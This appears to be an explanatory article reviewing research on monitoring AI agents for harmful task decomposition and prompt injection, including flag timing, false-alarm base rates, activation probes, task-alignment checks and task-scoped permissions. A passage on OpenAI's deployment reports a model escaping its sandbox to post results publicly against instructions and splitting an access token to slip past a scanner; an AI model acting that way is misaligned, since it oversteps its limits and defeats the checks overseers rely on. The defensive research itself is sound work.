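Reading the whole history helps monitors detect harmful tasks that have been split into smaller requests. The monitor that read single messages missed 22 per cent of the harmful traces, while the monitor that scored the intent behind the whole history missed 4 per cent. Mixing in harmless requests lowered recall by at most five percentage points for any of the prompted designs.

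The whole-history design did little better than guessing on injection. Every injection trace contains the planted instruction, even the harmless ones in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor that looks for malicious intent anywhere in the conversation finds it in harmless and harmful traces alike. Gemma gave the maximum score to 63 per cent of the harmless traces, and no threshold could separate those from the harmful ones. These flags might help a security team that wants to hear about every attempted attack, but they are useless for deciding whether to stop the agent.

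The wording of the prompt accounts for much of this difference. One of Chen and colleagues' prompts covers only the user's messages and the tools' replies. When the researchers added the agent's messages and changed the question to ask about the agent's latest action, the AUC on injection rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6 27B.

Small models could detect decomposition but were much worse at detecting injection. With the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the design that scores the latest action in context had an AUC of 0.90 on decomposition and 0.81 on injection. With the 27-billion-parameter version, the AUCs were 0.95 and 0.98.

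The guard models did better with the whole transcript than they had on single requests. In DecompBench, guard models labelled about 97 per cent of the harmful subtasks harmless. In the Oxford researchers' test, Llama Guard 4 read the accumulated transcript and caught 83 per cent of the ordinary decompositions but only 49 per cent of the injections. The added history may not explain the whole improvement, because the two tests used different tasks and the Oxford researchers set a threshold on the model's estimated probability of harm instead of using its yes-or-no verdict.

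### When the first flag comes

A monitor that recognises a theft after the file has gone is of limited use. The researchers therefore also checked whether the first flag fell inside a harm window, which runs from the evidence onset E (the agent's first harmful commitment) to the execution onset X (the tool call that carries out the overall goal). A flag is on time if

E ≤ t* ≤ X.

In the trace with the deceptive email, for example, the agent drafts the email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 is early because a draft by itself harms nobody, and a flag at message 71 is late.

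The table shows where the first flags fell in the decomposition traces. The second column uses the threshold that gives the best timing on the test itself. The other columns use a threshold that the researchers set beforehand on 58 separate harmless traces, as a company would have to do.

| Design | In the window, best threshold | In the window, threshold set beforehand | Early | Late | Never flagged |
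|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract, then score | 50% | 38% | 52% | 2% | 8% |
| Latest action in context | 43% | 21% | 74% | 1% | 4% |
| Single message | 33% | 33% | 44% | 1% | 22% |
| Whole history | 17% | 4% | 89% | 1% | 6% |

Even the best design raises its first flag inside the window in only half of the cases, and nearly all the mistimed flags are early. Timing is much easier in injection cases, where the harm starts as soon as the agent obeys the planted instruction. The design that scores the latest action in context was on time in 95 per cent of them.

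Early flags are less of a failure than they appear to be in the table. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or searching for someone's passwords. Two were on actions that were already harmful, so the label marking the start of the window came too late, and only one was a mistake. Much of the poor result for the whole-history design also comes from flagging the user's request one message before the agent acts on it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its share of well-timed flags rose from 17 to 41 per cent.

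The start of the window is also uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 5, chose it for each trace. A model from another company labelled 40 of the same traces and chose the same message in 27. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful decompositions, and the researchers left those traces out of the recall and timing figures.

An early flag probably causes the most difficulty for the person who reviews it. An analyst who opens the alert at message 14 finds only some searches and an unsent draft, and may reasonably dismiss the alert. If the monitor stops the agent automatically, an early flag prevents the harm just as well as a flag in the window. False alarms on honest users who do similar preparation already count towards the 10 per cent limit.

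### When the agent refuses

To test whether monitors respond to what the agent does or to how the request sounds, the researchers copied harmful traces up to a chosen point and then had the agent refuse. When the refusal replaces the first harmful commitment, the agent has done nothing the benchmark counts as harmful. Designs that score the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these traces with most monitor models. The whole-history design flagged 82 to 99 per cent with the nine models for which it had a usable threshold.

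The designs made errors at different steps. The monitors that scored actions rarely flagged the refusal itself, because they had already flagged some of the preparation. The whole-history monitor usually scored the refusal between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. When an agent refuses because a series of requests looks like fraud, it in effect confirms that the user may be planning fraud.

The researchers count all these flags as false positives, but whether they are depends partly on whose objective the monitor should infer, the user's or the agent's. The user who split up the theft still wants the customer records after the agent refuses. A provider deciding whether to suspend that user's account would want the flag, but a company that only wants to stop harmful actions would not need it, because the agent has already refused.

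### One real alert in a thousand

A false-positive rate of 10 per cent is far too high for most monitoring of live systems. With one harmful trace in 10,000 and a recall of 95 per cent, as in the earlier base-rate example, only about one alert in 1,050 is real. A company whose agents produce 10,000 traces a day would have to review about 1,000 false alerts a day to catch roughly one theft.

Raising the threshold may not help, because language models tend to give many traces the same high score. If 5 per cent of harmless traces receive the maximum score, any threshold that flags anything flags at least those 5 per cent. The researchers tested Gemma with three designs on both kinds of attack. With a false-positive limit of 2 per cent instead of 10, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold.

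A second check could remove some of the false alerts. In Canale's simulated company, a language model that reviewed other detectors' alerts removed about 90 per cent of the false positives, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks those detectors had found. At the same rates, about one alert in 170 here would be real, so reviewing them would still be a poor use of an analyst's time.

### Predicting harm before it shows

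The Oxford traces contain harmful actions for a monitor to find. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows the monitor only the steps before the first openly unethical one, and the monitor has to predict whether the trace will become unethical. The 1,000 short traces cover five areas of life, including university admissions, contracts and cybersecurity. They come in pairs that share a task, one honest and one with a hidden objective. In one example, an admissions officer publishes the criteria, changes the weights in the scoring guide and discusses how well applicants fit with particular professors. The hidden objective is to preselect candidates who have ties to particular professors.

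The benchmark's main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. On a set that is half harmful, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667. People scored 0.907 on a sample of the traces, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4. The three guard models scored between 0.175 and 0.261, far below the score for flagging everything.

The human score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers discarded annotators who scored below 0.3, and those who remained agreed with each other only moderately. The score also shows that the honest and dishonest traces differ before the openly unethical step, since nobody could have beaten chance if both had started with the same actions.

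F1 on a balanced set is a poor guide to performance when harm is rare. The researchers recalculated precision assuming that 8 per cent of cases are harmful, which is their estimate of the share of chatbot queries that are malicious.

| Monitor | F1, half the traces harmful | Harmful traces missed | Precision, 8% of traces harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
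| Qwen3-30B | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 0.588 | 52.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.627 | 44.5% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 89.6% |

Ranking the models by F1 gives a very different order from ranking them by how many harmless traces they flag. Gemma 3 has the highest F1 in the table, but its precision implies that it flags about 14 per cent of harmless traces. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest F1 and flags only about 0.4 per cent of them. If one trace in 10,000 were harmful, about one in 100 of GPT-OSS-120B's alerts would be real, compared with one in 1,600 of Gemma 3's. A company short of analysts might well choose GPT-OSS-120B, even though it misses 62 per cent of harmful traces.

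GPT-5.4's perfect precision means it raised no false alarms in this test. But only 500 of the 1,000 traces are harmless, and a monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on them. At that rate, if one trace in 10,000 were harmful, about one alert in 90 would be real.

### Does it help to reason, or to read the agent's reasoning?

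*PreAct-Bench* found that reasoning before answering lowered the average F1 of all four Qwen3 models it compared. The 8-billion-parameter model's score seems to have dropped partly because the model became more cautious about flagging harm, since it missed more harm but also raised fewer false alarms. With reasoning, the 30-billion-parameter model missed nearly twice as much harm as without it and gained no precision. The most common faults in the Qwen3 models' reasoning were trusting anything that followed a formal procedure and judging each step separately, which is how a filter on single actions goes wrong.

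The Oxford results on step-by-step reasoning were mixed. Four of Chen and colleagues' prompts came in versions with and without a request for it. The request raised the AUC on decomposition for all four when Gemma was the monitor and lowered it for all four when Qwen3.6 was.

Reasoning can also break a monitor without anyone noticing. When the researchers ran Qwen3.6 with its default settings, it used up its allowed output on reasoning before it gave a score, and the software recorded the lowest score whenever this happened. The AUC for one prompt fell from 0.967 to 0.500. The monitor gave 10 different scores instead of 303 and wrote more than three times as much text per trace. A company could check for both changes without knowing which traces were harmful.

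A monitor can also read the agent's written reasoning. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, gave agents control of a computer and asked them to carry out harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting the system logs. They had four language models monitor the agents' actions, with and without the written reasoning. Average accuracy was 77 per cent, and reading the reasoning improved it only modestly. Accuracy combines missed harm with false alarms, so a company can't work out from this figure how many alerts to expect.

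Most of these tasks were openly harmful and stated in a single instruction, so the monitors' difficulty had little to do with decomposition. They may have struggled because a long series of terminal commands is harder to interpret than a conversation. Tian and colleagues found that monitoring the agents was much harder than monitoring chatbots' answers.

### Reading a model's internal states

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answer leaves out. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested this with pairs of traces that had identical messages and actions. The traces differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which was missing some information in the unsafe trace. The answers of three guard models did not distinguish the traces, but a simple measurement of the models' internal activity ranked the unsafe trace higher in up to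 94 per cent of pairs. When the researchers made the same change to a tool the agent never used, the measurement dropped to about chance, as it should.

They built a monitor called TACIT on this finding. It passes the finished trace through an ordinary language model, records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers x, and calculates

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c))).

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant c, 5,121 numbers in all for a model with 4 billion parameters. A more elaborate version combines several layers. TACIT reads the activity of its own model, not that of the agent it monitors, so a company that rents an agent and has only the trace can still run it. The probes that Arghal and colleagues used on their grid-walking agent require access to the agent's internal activity.

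Jiao and Anderson tested it on six sets of agent traces and scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless traces. Random guessing on an evenly split set scores about 50 per cent.

| Monitor | Trained on part of all six sets | Each set left out of training in turn |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, the best guard model tested | 62.3% | 61.1% |
| TACIT, one layer | 80.7% | 62.6% |
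| TACIT, several layers | 86.2% | 65.7% |

The headings apply only to TACIT, since the researchers used AgentDoG as released. TACIT loses most of its lead on kinds of trace that were not in its training data. On TraceSafe, the set that supplied the matched pairs, the multi-layer version fell from 86.5 to 48.3 per cent when its training data excluded that set. So internal states do contain useful evidence, but a monitor trained on examples of harm may learn much that is specific to those examples.

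TACIT's speed is a more dependable advantage. It took 40 milliseconds per trace, compared with 215 for a guard model of the same size that writes out its verdict. It also trained in about a sixth of the time needed to retrain the whole model on the same data, and the version with several layers was slightly more accurate than the retrained model. But TACIT classifies finished traces, so these results don't show whether it could stop a theft in time. They also don't show how many alerts it would produce, because macro-F1 sets no limit on false alarms.

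### What the laboratories run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor used on real work. The company had let some staff use a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one session, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then also posted the results publicly on GitHub to follow the project's instructions. In another session, a scanner blocked an access token the model was trying to use. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

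OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole trace as it grows. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This is suited to cases where the user is honest and the agent goes too far. It would not stop a user who was splitting a theft into steps that each look normal, because she would tell the agent to continue.

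To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and missed only low-severity ones. Its examples of low severity include the model trying, without a good reason, to log in to other employees' machines, which some companies would consider more serious.

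The post does not give the number of sessions, the share of bad actions caught or the false alarm rate. It describes the first version as deliberately conservative and mentions continuing work to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently a nuisance. OpenAI also says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is mildly reassuring, although everyone else might also have missed a circumvention that the monitor missed.

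Anthropic has used layered summaries to monitor computer use, the feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe the method in their post *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* and caution that it is early research. The system first summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries, according to a passage quoted by the software company Pieces. An unofficial rewrite of the post illustrates the need for this with a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or defrauding advertisers with fake clicks.

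Summaries bring together evidence from interactions that a monitor would otherwise judge separately. For the stolen customer records, one session's summary might mention an export of the table and another's might mention an upload. The second layer can connect the export to the upload only if the first layer's summaries mention both. Tian and colleagues found that hierarchical summarisation improved their monitors' performance by up to 13 per cent, but still considered monitoring unreliable.

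### How varied are the harmless traces?

The false-positive rates in these studies apply to real work only if the harmless traces resemble real work. In the Oxford benchmark, the decomposition results are based on 525 harmless traces averaging about 28 messages. A single model wrote them all and also simulated the fixed set of 25 tools used in them. An agent that fixes bugs, drafts invoices and pulls sales reports all week will produce longer and messier traces, with failed commands and abandoned attempts.

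The harmless injection traces are unrepresentative in another way, because an attacker has planted an instruction in every one. They are a good test of whether a monitor can tell an attempted attack from a successful one, but they can't show how often it would flag traces with no attack, which would be most of a company's traces.

Ordinary harmless tasks may also be too easy to tell from harmful ones. The hardest cases for a monitor are legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as an engineer testing the company's own defences or moving the customer table to a new provider. The pairs in *PreAct-Bench* are closer to these cases, since both traces in a pair concern the same task. But each trace has only five to ten steps, and a language model wrote these traces too.

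The samples are also too small to confirm the low false-alarm rates required for monitoring. Axelsson wanted fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 events. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor meets that standard for traces, a company would have to test it on about 300,000 harmless traces and get no false alarms.

A company can estimate a monitor's false-positive rate on its own agents without labeling any traces. Because harm is rare, nearly every alert in a month of ordinary traffic is false, so the share of traces that the monitor flags is close to its false-positive rate. Recall is much harder to measure this way, because a month of traffic may not contain a single theft.

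The measured rate also changes with the workload. Suppose a monitor flags 1 per cent of an agent's coding sessions and 20 per cent of its data migrations. If migrations make up 5 per cent of the agent's work, the monitor flags about 2 per cent of all traces. If a large project raises that share to 30 per cent, it flags almost 7 per cent, although neither the monitor nor the agent has changed. A language model can judge an agent without a record of its history, but the company still has to choose a threshold, and one that suited last month's work may produce too many alerts this month.

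## Checking actions against a stated task

Copying the whole customer table is normal during a migration and alarming during a bug fix. A monitor that applies one threshold to all of an agent's work handles this difference badly. A company that has recorded the request can check whether the actions serve it, without having to infer what the actor is trying to do. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach for AI agents, replacing "Is this harmful?" with "Does this serve the intended tasks?"

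Such a check needs a task recorded before the work began and a list of the permissions and data it requires. A rule or a language model then compares the trace with both. The company also has to decide how to handle a mismatch. It can block the action, ask the user, tell the agent to reconsider, or log the mismatch for an analyst.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) separates checking the whole trace from checking each action. In its example, a user asks a cooking assistant for recipes. Searching for vegetarian dinners serves the request, but opening the user's medical records does not. An assistant that recorded sound in the kitchen to catch mentions of ingredients might stay on task overall and still take an action that nobody authorised. Actions that are each justified can also add up to more than the task needs. A sales report that needs 500 customer records could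 justify reading any single record but not all 200,000, so the check also has to compare the running total with what the task needs.

### What a recorded backup job adds

Reading, compressing and storing the customer records fitted four objectives equally well. Suppose the company has recorded one job for the service account: at 2 a.m. every day, read the table, compress it and write one copy to the backup area.

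| What happens | Comparison with the recorded job |
|---|---|
| The account reads, compresses and stores one copy at two in the morning | Matches |
| It does the same at four in the afternoon | No job covers it |
| It writes a second copy to general storage during the backup | The job needs one copy, in a different place |
| It sends the file to an outside address | The job includes no transfer |
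| It makes the usual backup, and a thief fetches the file later through another account | Matches |

With the record, the company can tell the afternoon copy from the backup, although the actions are the same. It can also tell a migration from a theft, even though they share the fourth action too. If a migration ticket names the new provider's address, the company can expect a transfer to that address and no other. But the record doesn't help if a thief lets the backup run and then uses another account to collect the file. The mismatch is then in that account's trace, and the company will notice it only if it also records that account's tasks.

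An unrecorded copy may still be legitimate, because people forget to file tickets. Suppose that one copy in a thousand is a theft and that thieves never file a ticket. If the company records 99 per cent of its legitimate copies, an unrecorded copy has about a 9 per cent chance of being a theft. If it records only 90 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent. The check is therefore much more useful when honest staff record their work carefully.

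### Behavioural twins

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied how to find AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. Their work shows why a company needs information from outside the trace. One of their test agents is a Python script that keeps a connection open to Anthropic's model service and passes commands to a shell. Its "behavioural twin" is the same script with the same connection pattern, except that it connects to a public index of Python software.

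They describe a running program p by two sets of features, its behaviour β(p) and its identities ι(p), which are the names of the software and of the services it contacts. If a and b are twins, then β(a) = β(b), so any detector f that uses only behaviour must give

f(a) = f(b).

It either misses the agent or flags the harmless script.

On one workstation, Canale and Soulis ran 12 agents and 9 harmless programs, including three twins, five times each. Two simple behavioural rules checked for a program with an encrypted connection and a shell running under it. One rule found 9 of the agents and the other found 10, but both also flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Canale and Soulis's own program, Agent Detector, also looks up the remote service in a catalogue of AI providers. It found every agent in most of the runs and flagged nothing harmless.

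Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these scores overstate Agent Detector's performance, because they had used some of the same tests to correct it. It also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, and another that ran for only five seconds. They concede that richer behavioural features, such as the timing of a model's replies, might separate agents from twins.

Better sensors would still not show which agents the company has approved. Canale and Soulis write that authorisation is "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour". Two employees could run identical agents when only one of them has permission, and an investigator would have to check the list of approvals to find out which. An employee can also steal records with an approved agent, so the list doesn't reveal what an approved agent is being used for. A stated task is a narrower policy that authorises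 one job instead of one tool.

### Comparing the trace with the request

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, an experimental part of Meta's open-source security software for agents. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to read the agent's reasoning and actions so far and look for departures from the user's stated objective. If an agent planning a beach holiday starts summarising the user's chat history, the software should stop it before it sends the summary anywhere.

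Task Shield, the system that Jia and colleagues built, breaks the comparison into steps.

1. A language model extracts every instruction from each new message, including implied ones. The user's instructions form the list of tasks.
2. The model scores each instruction from the agent or a tool between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each task.
3. The system adds up the scores. A total of zero means that the instruction serves none of the tasks.
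4. The system blocks any tool call that fails the check and reminds the agent what the user wanted.

Actions that only prepare for the task can also get high scores. For example, if the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free gets a high score even though it doesn't book one.

Both groups used AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with 97 tasks. The table shows results for the same type of attack before and after adding the check.

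| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck, on traces from ten models | 17.6% → 2.9% | 47.7% → 43.1% |
| Task Shield, with GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 69.1% → 73.2% |
| Task Shield, with GPT-4o-mini | 27.2% → 2.2% | 68.0% → 68.0% |

The drop from 47.7 to 43.1 per cent means that AlignmentCheck flagged nearly one in ten of the tasks that agents had completed correctly. On Meta's own test of 600 scenarios, its false-positive rate was below 4 per cent and its recall was above 80 per cent. Chennabasappa and colleagues also ran it on stored traces and counted an attack as stopped if the check flagged the trace at any point, so some flags may have come too late to prevent the attack.

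Task Shield's apparent improvement in ordinary work is a difference of four tasks, which could be chance because Jia and colleagues ran each task once. They did not test attackers who adapt to the check.

A more recent system checks single actions by agents that use a computer through its screen and keyboard. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reports a precision of 85.4 per cent, a recall of 75.1 per cent and an accuracy of 84.5 per cent. These figures imply that the system flagged about 9 per cent of the actions that served the task. If its errors were independent, a session of twenty legitimate actions would have an 85 per cent chance of at least one false flag. The researchers attribute some of the errors to "an overly narrow notion of task relevance".

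In the AgentDojo tests, the user is honest and the harmful instruction comes from an outsider, so the user's request is a reliable standard for judging the agent's actions. The results can't show how well the checks would work when the user is the attacker.

### Permissions for one task

A company can also use the task to set the agent's permissions. If a backup job comes with permission to write only to the backup area, the account cannot send the file out, even if the person controlling it wants to.

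*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measures what limiting an agent's credentials to its task prevents, separately from whether the agent falls for an attack. Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and planted a malicious instruction in each. Five small open models read the instruction and chose an action. He then replayed each action with a broad credential that allowed everything and with credentials limited to the task.

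The models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times. With the broad credential, 1,649 of these actions went through, and the share of decisions that led to harm ranged from 8.9 to 37.8 per cent across models. With the limited credentials, none went through, and the service refused none of the 2,463 requests that the task permitted.

The zero follows almost directly from the design, because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct list of permissions for each task and every attack needed a permission that wasn't on the list. An attack that used only permitted actions would have succeeded. He did not score the agents' final answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much useful work they finished.

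Working out the right permissions automatically is harder. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants an agent a permission only if company policy allows it for the employee's department, a small language model predicts from the task description that the agent will need it, and no rule forbids it in combination with the other permissions. The model was trained on 500 example tasks.

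Noyan gave each of 15 permissions a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31. Compared with granting everything, the department limits alone removed 27.9 per cent of the weight, and the full system removed 84.4 per cent. But 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed.

The language model caused most of these losses. On its own, it withheld a necessary permission from 21 per cent of tasks and granted an unnecessary one to 23 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a necessary permission from 11 per cent but granted an unnecessary one to 42 per cent. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that real use would require fewer than 10 per cent of tasks to lose a necessary permission and a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

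The 84.4 per cent figure is also an incomplete measure of success, because a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. *MetaPermit* (2026) makes the same point about attack success rates, which fall to zero if the agent never acts, so it also reports the share of cases that are both secure and complete.

Noyan's rules on combinations come closest to assessing what a set of actions can do together. One rule stops most departments from having an agent that can both read a database and make web requests, because an agent with both permissions could take data out. The rules made no difference when the language model had already narrowed the permissions. When Noyan removed the model and applied the rules to every permission a department might use, they blocked 31 per cent of the data analysts' legitimate tasks. Across the whole company, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would have used only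 one permission of the forbidden pair. Blocking the second permission only when an agent tries to use it should allow nearly all of these tasks, but Noyan has not tested this.

### Settling the goal before the agent acts

Each of these methods needs a clear task, and people often write unclear ones. "Take care of this email" could mean summarising it, replying to it, archiving it or deleting it. An agent that picks the wrong meaning may carry out the wrong task flawlessly. Suresh Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, call this wrong-goal execution.

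Their method infers the goal from the request before the agent has any tools.

1. It lists the goals that the request could mean and gives each a confidence score.
2. It treats the request as unclear if the best score p₁ is below a minimum τ, or if its lead over the second-best score p₂ is smaller than a margin δ. Missing details, vague verbs and actions such as sending or deleting can also count.
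3. If the request is unclear, the only action open to the agent is to ask the user.
4. Otherwise, the method works out which tools lead to the goal and gives the agent only the next one.

Suppose the scores for the email are 0.45 for replying and 0.40 for archiving, and δ is 0.1. The lead is only 0.05, so the agent has to ask.

Suresh Babu and Shukla tested this method on 120 tasks with seven models. It completed 97.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 80.1 per cent for a version that always acted on the most likely goal. The rate at which the system acted on the wrong goal fell from 19.4 to 2.5 per cent overall, and from 46.8 to 2.1 per cent on the ambiguous requests.

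However, the method also asked for clarification in 16.8 per cent of the runs where the request was already clear. It completed 94.6 per cent of all the runs with clear requests, compared with 98.9 per cent for a simpler method that chose the goal whose description was closest to the request. A company might accept the extra questions before an agent deletes files but not before it looks up a meeting. The tasks were synthetic, the tools were simulated, and the candidate goals came from a fixed set, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a user had a goal outside that set.

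### Vague, partial and false tasks

A task as broad as "improve the codebase" narrows the inference only a little, because almost any change to a file contributes something to it. Task Shield blocks only actions that contribute nothing. A company can still conclude that the agent doesn't need the customer table. A method like GIST-CMTF might prompt the user to say "fix the three failing tests", which is specific enough to check, but the check then depends on whoever writes the details, who may not be the user. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete her to-do list. The tasks then come from the list, so anyone who can add an item to it can expand what the agent may do.

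A check can also be too strict and block legitimate detours. A shop's checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, which the user never mentioned. *AgentDyn* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks contained few such helpful instructions, so defences could look secure by holding the agent to its first plan. One of these defences, CaMeL, had stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while still letting the agent complete many tasks. With CaMeL, the agent completed none of AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks, according to *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence that updates its rules as the work proceeds. DRIFT struck the best balance in that comparison, but all the defences did poorly. *No More, No Less* (2026) found a similar problem with terminal agents. Defences made them less likely to follow unrelated instructions, but mostly by also suppressing information that the task required.

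The stated task narrows the range of objectives that could explain the actions, since even a detour has to contribute to the task. But someone has to decide which detours to allow. If the agent decides, it can mistake a planted instruction for a helpful one, and if the user decides, she may have to approve a large number of steps.

When a user splits a theft into pieces, each piece comes with its own stated task. "Compress the customer export" describes what the agent then does, so the action passes the check, and a system like Noyan's would grant only the permissions it needs. The match shows that the agent obeyed the request, but not what the request was for. A reviewer who took it as a sign of innocence would be worse off than one with no record. Detecting the theft is then left to someone who can compare the user's requests with each other. A company could require each request to name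 an approved project and check the combined actions against that project, but a thief would also name an approved project.

The thief could also lie about the task's whole purpose, for example by recording it as a migration and giving his own server as the new provider's address. Noyan expects the permission model to grant too much when somebody has tampered with the task description. Every action then fits the stated task, so comparing the two cannot expose the lie. Asking him for clarification doesn't help either, because he can lie again. Catching the lie is left to the person who approves the task, who can check things that aren't in the trace, such as whether the company has a contract with that provider. The lie still limits the thief to actions a migration would involve, so he cannot also read the payroll.

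A request can change as it passes through several agents. Suppose a sales manager asks for a summary of the quarter. Her agent asks a second agent for "all customers", and the second asks a third to export the table. Each agent follows its instructions, but the manager never wanted an export. Pogorelec notes that agents working several layers deep in another process can also be hard to trace.

The company can attach the manager's original request to every handover and compare the export with it. It can also reduce the permissions at each step. Noyan notes that older security systems trusted a program to reduce its own permissions before passing them on, and argues that a separate service has to do this for AI agents. With both measures, the original task also narrows what can be inferred about the third agent's objective. Without them, each agent states the task for the next one, and an agent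 that has read a planted instruction can pass it on as an ordinary request.
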